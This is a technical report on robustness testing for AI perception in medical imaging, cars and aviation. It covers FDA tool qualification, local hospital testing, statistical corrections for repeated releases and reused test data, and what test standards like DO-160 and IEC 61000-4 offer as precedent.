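FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* lists 21 qualified tools, and none is an image dataset for testing the robustness of AI. The latest tool, from February 2026, compares two digital pathology slide viewers pixel by pixel. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* excludes viewers that deliberately alter the image, for example by compressing it.

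A group that included FDA scientists planned to have pathologists label breast cancer images for the density of immune cells in the tissue, and to get the resulting dataset qualified for any developer to use. *Report on computational assessment of Tumor Infiltrating Lymphocytes from the International Immuno-Oncology* described the plan in 2020. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the pilot exposed shortcomings in the labelling and that the main study began in June 2023. The dataset is not on the FDA's list. *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional cohort for a dataset of pathologist annotations* describes how the project selects more cases from underrepresented groups and more that are easy to misjudge. The overall score therefore needs reweighting to represent ordinary patients.

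The FDA has qualified a simulator that predicts how much a metal nail in the thigh bone heats up during an MRI scan, but no simulator on its list generates images for testing AI. FDA researchers have built one that could be used for this. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova and Saharkhiz (2023) simulated mammograms at four levels of breast density and several radiation doses. As expected, AI found tumours less well in denser breasts. As with simulated fog, somebody would still have to show that AI makes the same errors on real images.

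The FDA also publishes tools that it has not qualified, such as an x-ray simulator in an archived edition of its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. Its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* states that the agency has not evaluated the suitability of these tools for any specific context of use, so a manufacturer that uses one still has to defend the choice.

Benchmarks may become more important for software that generates text or other open-ended output. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that proposes benchmarking such devices first and then confirming their performance clinically. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several forms of confirmation, ranging from using old patient records to running a new clinical study. The FDA's paper is not guidance and does not commit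 the agency to anything.

### How widely manufacturers test

Public records suggest that many authorised devices have had little testing across hospitals. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices. About half had a reported clinical performance study when authorised, and a quarter were explicitly documented as having none. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations included results by sex, and only a quarter addressed age groups.

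The number of hospitals where a device was tested is harder to establish. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* notes that few of the 130 devices in an earlier review had been studied at more than one site. The language models it used to extract the number of sites from FDA summaries agreed with human readers in 82% of cases. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in abdominal radiology, found a similar gap in academic research, where fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies tested the software on outside data.

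A manufacturer may have done a test that the public summary doesn't report, since these summaries leave out much of what the FDA sees. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software has only the summary.

### Testing at each hospital

One response is for every hospital to test the software on its own patients before using it. *TRIAGE* argues that results from a single centre may depend on its scanners and habits, and that performance can decline unnoticed as equipment and patients change. It calls for separate results for each site and repeated tests over time. Only a local test includes the hospital's own scanner, laboratory and patients together. The local slide that raised accuracy by 12 points in Camelyon17-WILDS also suggests how far a network's accuracy can fall short at a new site.

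The main objection to having each hospital test the software is that most see too few cancers to measure its sensitivity precisely. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital has to examine 10,000 patients to collect about 100 cancers. If the software finds 90 of them, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is still only about 84%. Testing also requires someone to establish the correct diagnoses. Smaller hospitals may be unable to afford this, and could go without software that would have helped their patients. If hospitals then adjust the software themselves, the manufacturer's test results no longer apply to the version in use.

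A local test can be much cheaper if it only has to detect a serious failure, not prove a level of performance. Suppose a hospital rescans 30 stored slides with known cancer and investigates if the software misses seven or more. If the software's sensitivity is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is only 3%. The test has an 84% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, but only a 15% chance of detecting a fall to 85%.

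If twenty hospitals pooled their results, they would have 600 slides, and a drop in sensitivity to 85% would mean about 90 misses instead of 60. They would notice this decline if it affected all of them, as a faulty update might. A decline at one hospital with a new scanner would not be noticeable in the total, so each hospital would still have to look at its own 30 slides.

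## Whether one test can serve several sectors

One robustness test for cars, aircraft and medical imaging would save money and let authorities compare results. But the sectors differ in which errors do harm, how often difficult conditions occur and what a manufacturer must do before changing the network. In the table, the aviation example is runway detection and the medical example is cancer detection.

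| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | Missing a pedestrian, braking for nothing | A plausible but wrong runway position | Missing a cancer, flagging a healthy patient |
| Severity | Usually one or a few deaths | Possibly hundreds of deaths | One patient per error, but the same error can recur in many patients |
| Exposure to difficult conditions | Darkness every day, fog and snow depending on the region | Haze, low sun and altered markings, depending on the airport | A new scanner can affect every patient at a hospital |
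| Fallback | A supervising driver, or stopping the car | Pilots, radio guidance, a second approach | A clinician who also examines the image |
| Updates | Possible every few weeks | Rare | Occasional, for example once a year |
| Approval of changes | The manufacturer certifies compliance itself (US), or the approval authority reviews the change (UN rules) | The authority or an approved design organisation | The FDA, unless an agreed change control plan covers the change |
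| A test's route to official standing | A test in law (US), or evidence in a safety case (UN rules) | An acceptable means of compliance | A qualified test tool |

Sectors differ in how their systems encounter unfamiliar conditions, as well as in how often. If a car spends 1% of its time in fog and its detector misses ten percentage points more pedestrians in fog, the overall miss rate rises by 0.1 points. A cancer detector that loses ten points of sensitivity on a hospital's only scanner does so for every patient there.

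The consequences of a false alarm from an OOD detector depend on the fallback. If software returns no result for 1% of slides, a pathologist examines them, which would probably have happened anyway. Pilots can abandon an approach and try again, which takes more time and fuel. A driverless car on a motorway still has to perceive the road until it has stopped safely.

Different update cycles also make it hard for sectors to share a test. Christensen and colleagues describe a mismatch between machine learning, in which developers repeatedly retrain on new data, and aviation standards such as DO-178C, which require documents and reviews at fixed stages. A three-month test would be useless to a carmaker with monthly releases, though it would hardly delay an aircraft programme.

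### How exposure reverses a ranking

Suppose that a common test measures two pedestrian detectors in fog and in the dark.

| | Missed in fog | Missed in the dark | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Model B | 6% | 2% | 4% |

The plain average gives no reason to prefer either. To find out which is better in a particular place, an engineer weights each miss rate by how often the condition occurs:

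| Where the car drives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fog, 25% darkness | 1.52% | 0.56% |
| 10% fog, 5% darkness | 0.50% | 0.70% |

These figures are shares of all encounters with pedestrians and exclude misses in clear daylight. At the first location, model B misses just over a third as many pedestrians as model A, but at the second, model A misses fewer. With these miss rates, model A is better wherever fog is more common than darkness.

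Severity can reverse the ranking again. Suppose a miss in the dark does three times as much harm as one in fog, because drivers slow down in fog. In the foggy place, model A then scores 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1 and model B scores 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, so model B is now better, even though fog is twice as common as darkness there.

All these rankings come from the same four measurements. A common test could therefore serve users with different needs if it reported each condition separately and let them set the weights. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) already reports results this way for separate slices of the ODD. Users still need good data on exposure. If a manufacturer knows only that darkness accounts for 5% of driving and fog for between 3% and 8%, it can't determine which model is better, even if it knows the miss rates exactly.

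### Twelve releases in a year

A carmaker that updates its network every month takes the test 12 times a year. Suppose that all 12 releases are inadequate and that each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

An aircraft manufacturer that submits one inadequate version in the same year has a 5% chance of getting it through the test. The same test and pass mark therefore give the public much less protection from a manufacturer that updates often. Assuming twelve inadequate releases in a row is pessimistic, but a regulator needs a test that also works on a bad manufacturer.

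Testers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the 12 releases, so that an inadequate release has a 0.42% chance of passing. If the test allows no failures and the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, each release needs about 5,500 trials instead of 3,000.

This calculation assumes new images for every release, which would require 66,000 trials a year. Reusing old images is tempting, especially in medicine, where each image needs a reliable diagnosis.

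### How tuning to a reused test adds bias

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a detector that all miss 4% of pedestrians, and tests them on the same 2,000 pedestrians. By chance, the measured miss rates will scatter around 4% with a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. If the versions make independent errors, the lowest of the 20 measured miss rates will be about 3.2% on average. The developer releases that version and reports 3.2%, but it still misses 4% on new images. Testing on 20,000 pedestrians would reduce this bias, raising the lowest measured miss rate to about 3.7%.

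This can happen without anyone cheating. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that researchers commonly tune a network's settings directly on the test set.

Reusing test data can do harm even if the developer learns only whether each version passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which the developer's first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, when a change passed, went further in the same direction. Each test used a 10% significance level, with no correction for repeated testing. In 75% of the simulations, at least one harmful change passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had improved by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

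Feng and colleagues include FDA scientists, and their remedy starts by limiting what the developer learns. If testers report only a pass or a fail, the developer's next version can depend only on the results so far. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Over 12 releases, that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 possible versions

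Dividing the permitted 5% risk among all 4,095 possible versions keeps the overall risk at 5%, whatever the developer does with the results. If testers also announce a score as a whole-number percentage, each test can lead to up to 101 possible next versions, and the total becomes enormous. The table gives the number of trials needed for a limit of one failure in 1,000.

| Situation | Trials needed in total |
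|---|---|
| One release | 3,000 |
| 12 releases, new images each time | 66,000 |
| 12 releases, same images, pass or fail only | 11,300 |
| 12 releases, same images, score in whole per cent | 54,000 |

Carefully reusing images therefore costs much less than collecting new ones for every release. The guarantee holds only if the developers never see the images and the images still represent the inputs the network receives in use.

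Such corrections also block good updates. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, a developer retrained a model on a growing supply of data, so most changes were improvements. With 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, an average of two updates passed under the standard correction. Under the team's best method, 5.5 passed, and the final model had an AUROC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. This method carries forward the unused error allowance after each approval and accounts for the similarity between successive versions. Blocking an improvement can also harm patients, because they continue to get the worse version.

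### Evidence that reuse is often harmless

Benchmarks have held up under heavy reuse better than this theory suggests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites findings that the ranking of ImageNet classifiers hardly changed on new photographs and that public rankings on the competition site Kaggle were a good guide to rankings on hidden data.

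*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses one explanation, that a developer gains less from reusing a test when the task has many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a cancer detector may have only two, so it would have less of this protection. A stable ranking is also not enough for a safety case, because the same classifiers typically lost more than ten points of accuracy on the new photographs, which could turn a pass into a fail.

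### Four ways to protect a test

**Sealed test sets** prevent developers from training on the images, but every published score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Kaggle reduces this risk by splitting its test data. Entrants see their score on one part during the competition and on the other only at the end.

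**Limited submissions** slow the leak and prevent manufacturers from simply trying again. If the carmaker could submit each of its 12 inadequate releases twice, with independent results, the chance of at least one pass would rise from 46% to 71%. However, a manufacturer that has found a dangerous fault should be able to test the repair immediately, which a strict limit could prevent.

**Rotating samples** means testing each release on different images. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, giving the old one to developers for tuning. However, this makes releases harder to compare. If two releases each miss 4% of pedestrians on average and are tested on different sets of 5,000 pedestrians, their scores can differ by 0.8 points by chance.

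**Regression tests** run every release on the same earlier images to check whether it has lost an ability. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), an FDA-supported project, calls performance on earlier datasets "retention". Low retention may be a concern if the earlier data still represent some of the intended patients, but it hardly matters for images from an old scanner that every hospital has scrapped.

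A regression test should compare each release with the first approved version as well as the previous one. If the test allows each release to score half a point below the last, the score can fall six points over 12 releases without any of them failing. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this kind of gradual decline, known as bio-creep.

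These methods work best together. An authority could use a sealed, rotating sample for approval and give developers a fixed public set for regression tests. Euro NCAP similarly chooses test conditions at random, although its list of variants is public.

Each sector needs separate results for each condition so that it can apply its own weights, but these results also tell developers more about the hidden images. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses a ranking that reports only new best scores and has to stay accurate under every possible weighting of its criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm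 but multiplies the square root by ten.

If a carmaker's detector fails in fog, the tester should perhaps disclose the failure to the carmaker and then replace the fog images. The tester could instead send the detailed results to the authority and tell the carmaker only whether the detector passed, but hiding such a failure from the carmaker would be irresponsible.

### Who revises the test

A perception test needs regular revision because networks improve, sensors change and test images leak. The test's owner has to decide when to publish a new version, and regulators have to decide whether results from the old one still count. Standards for testing electrical equipment offer three models for the regulators' decision.

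The standard DO-160 specifies tests of aircraft equipment under heat, vibration, water, lightning and other stresses. In *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration treats these four versions as equally safe, provided that the manufacturer records which one it used. For some hazards, such as strong radio fields, the agency requires newer versions. Recording the version matters because the tests can change considerably. For example, version F halved the amount of water in the dripping test.

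The United Nations phases out old versions of its vehicle rules. UNECE's *Regulation No 10* (2012) covers electrical interference in vehicles, and its fourth series of amendments took effect in October 2011. For three years, countries had to accept vehicles approved under the previous series, and after five years they could refuse to register new vehicles approved under it. Approvals that the amendments did not affect remained valid.

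The US FDA's *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) of Medical Devices* (2022) explains that a manufacturer does not have to reassess or resubmit an already authorised device merely because a recognised standard on interference has changed.

For learned perception, it seems reasonable to apply the new test to the next release and let an approved network stay in use under the old one, unless the revision exposes a serious hazard. If new releases could still use the old test, a manufacturer could go on testing them with images that its developers have known for years. The test's owner should also run a group of existing networks on both versions. If they score three points lower on the new one, a manufacturer whose score drops by the same amount can show that its network has probably not become worse.

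DO-160 also shows how slowly a committee can work. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 135 Environmental Testing* (2025), the committee published the first version in 1975. Version G dates from December 2010. RTCA reports that the draft of version H attracted more than 2,000 comments. RTCA's *Ninety-Eighth Meeting Special Committee 135* (2026) lists the remaining comments and a vote on publication on the agenda for a meeting that ended on 3 September 2026, almost 16 years after version G. That gap is too long for a perception test, because ImageNet-C appeared in 2019 and its scores had levelled off among strong models by 2025.

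### The case for one common test

The most obvious advantage of a common test is that sectors can compare results. Developers in different sectors may start from the same pretrained vision model, and if a common test found that the model fails under mild blur, every sector would have a warning. Separate tests that used different kinds of blur might give results that nobody could reconcile.

A common test would also spread the cost. If ten manufacturers shared the 13,000 hours of labelling that a collection like ACDC requires, each would pay for 1,300 hours. Small companies, and sectors with few products, may not be able to afford a good test of their own.

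A widely used test also receives more scrutiny. Researchers were able to find the selection bias in the new ImageNet photographs because the procedure was public and many people cared about the result. A similar flaw in a private test for one kind of aircraft camera might go unnoticed for years. Sealing the test images limits this scrutiny, but outsiders can still examine the method and any images the owner has retired.

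### The case for separate tests

Inputs hardly overlap between sectors. Road scenes can contain fog but not the laboratory stains found in tissue slides, and blurring an image does not test a lidar. Even when two sectors share a disturbance, its effects may differ. The same blur might hide a distant runway that occupies seven pixels but leave a pedestrian at 10 metres easy to recognise.

The networks also have to produce different kinds of output. One has to draw a box around a person, another has to locate the corners of a runway, and a third has to decide whether tissue contains cancer. Expressing all three results as percentages would make them look comparable when they aren't. An error of 5% might mean one missed pedestrian in 20 in one test and one slightly misplaced corner in 20 in another.

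A common pass mark would be even harder to defend. No image test can show that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. A limit that a test can check, such as one failure in 1,000 trials, could be far too lax for landing an aircraft and needlessly strict for software that sorts slides before a pathologist reads them all.

Sectors also have to assess more than robustness. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares how standards cover five limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of explainability. UL 4600 covers all five, while ISO/IEC 24029 covers only robustness.

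These objections rule out a shared set of images with a shared pass mark. They are much weaker against a shared method, because the same statistics apply to rare failures in detecting pedestrians, runways and tumours.

### Common methods, sector-specific limits

Under a middle position, all sectors would share the procedures, data formats and statistics, but each would choose its own conditions, weights and pass marks.

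| Common to all sectors | Set by each sector |
|---|---|
| How to measure the severity of a disturbance, for example fog by visibility in metres | Which disturbances and severities to test |
| How to record the network, sensor, data and test version | Which classes and errors count |
| How to calculate confidence bounds, including for related images | The weight of each condition and error |
| How to correct for repeated releases and reused data | The pass mark and the permitted risk |

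ISO/IEC 24029-3 already supplies part of the left-hand column, but it leaves severity and sample size largely to the developer. A common method would have to specify these more tightly, because otherwise two developers could report passing the same "fog test" at very different severities.

### The electromagnetic precedent

Electrical equipment has to keep working near radio transmitters, switches and lightning. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes test methods for this in its IEC 61000-4 series. Each part covers a particular disturbance or test method, such as radio waves, bursts of short pulses or power surges. These basic standards set no limits or product-specific performance requirements. Product committees decide whether a test applies, at what level, and what counts as a failure, as IEC explains for its radio-wave test.

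IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility* (2001) justifies this division on the grounds that product committees know best what their equipment has to do and under what conditions it operates. For products without a standard of their own, the IEC also writes generic standards, one set for homes, offices and light industry and another for heavier industrial sites. Similar generic tests could cover learned perception in delivery robots or farm machines whose sectors have not yet written a test.

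Medical devices show how the division works. The FDA recommends established test methods but wants the pass criteria to be measurable, specific to the device and fixed before testing. It considers general criteria such as "operates as intended" too vague. Two ventilators with identical hardware may need different criteria if one is for adults and the other for newborns. For some laboratory equipment, the FDA recommends the test methods of an IEC standard with acceptance criteria specific to the device.

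The precedent across the three sectors is weaker than it first appears, because cars, aircraft and medical devices still do not share one set of methods after decades of work on electromagnetic immunity. The IEC leaves motor vehicles to specialised organisations, and UNECE bases its main vehicle tests on separate ISO methods. Under the 2012 text of the UNECE regulation, a car must withstand a radio field of 30 volts per metre over more than 90% of a wide frequency range, without any loss of performance in functions such as braking. The regulation lists the IEC's burst and surge tests only for vehicles connected to the power grid for charging. Aircraft equipment has its own standard, DO-160.

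Sectors share test methods where their environments overlap. A charging car and a washing machine connect to the same power grid, so the same surge test makes sense for both. The FDA recommends DO-160 for medical devices intended for use in aircraft. Similarly, cars and aircraft could share a method for grading fog or low sun, while pathology might share only the statistical methods and the tests for blur, compression and sensor noise.

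### What DO-160 adds

DO-160 combines standard test procedures with categories of severity. The manufacturer tests its equipment to certain categories and records them on a form. The installer then checks whether those categories suit the intended location. The same equipment may need the salt fog test in an exposed place but not deep inside the cabin. If the categories do not suit the location, somebody has to test the equipment again.

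A camera supplier could use the same system, for example by testing its pedestrian detector in fog and recording the miss rate at visibilities of 200, 100 and 50 metres. A manufacturer of slow delivery robots could accept the 50-metre result, while a carmaker might restrict its system to thinner fog. Neither would have to repeat the test if it used the same camera and network in the same way.

The FAA accepts DO-160 as one way to comply with aviation law, but warns that the tests do not measure how long equipment will last in service. It plans to recognise version H through a new advisory circular, according to RTCA's *December 2025 PMC Report* (2025). A perception test could have the same limited status.

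### Where the analogy fails

A radio field of 30 volts per metre is the same in every laboratory, and testers can measure fog by visibility in metres. There is no such unit for an unfamiliar vehicle, an unusual pose or another hospital's staining. A common method can define how to report these shifts, but it cannot define their size.

Engineers can also list the main electromagnetic disturbances in advance. The IEC's overview of them fits on half a page, although the IEC says that the levels in a given place are often only roughly known. Nobody can list every object that might appear on a road, so a detector could pass every category in the standard and still fail on an object that no category describes.

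Electrical laboratories can publish their test procedures in full, but a perception test also needs images that developers have not seen. If a manufacturer adds shielding to pass a radio-wave test, the shielding also works against similar radio waves outside the laboratory. A network trained on a perception test's fog images, however, may have learned something about those images that does not help in other fog.

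Updates make the difference larger. The FAA may accept old DO-160 results for a changed design if the manufacturer shows in detail that the changes do not affect them, and UNECE lets an authority decide that a modification is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect. An engineer can often make this argument for a new connector or a different display, but not for a retrained network, in which every weight may have changed. The manufacturer therefore has to run the test again after retraining. Rules for repeated releases and reused data would be a central part of any common method for learned perception, although the electrical standards hardly needed them.
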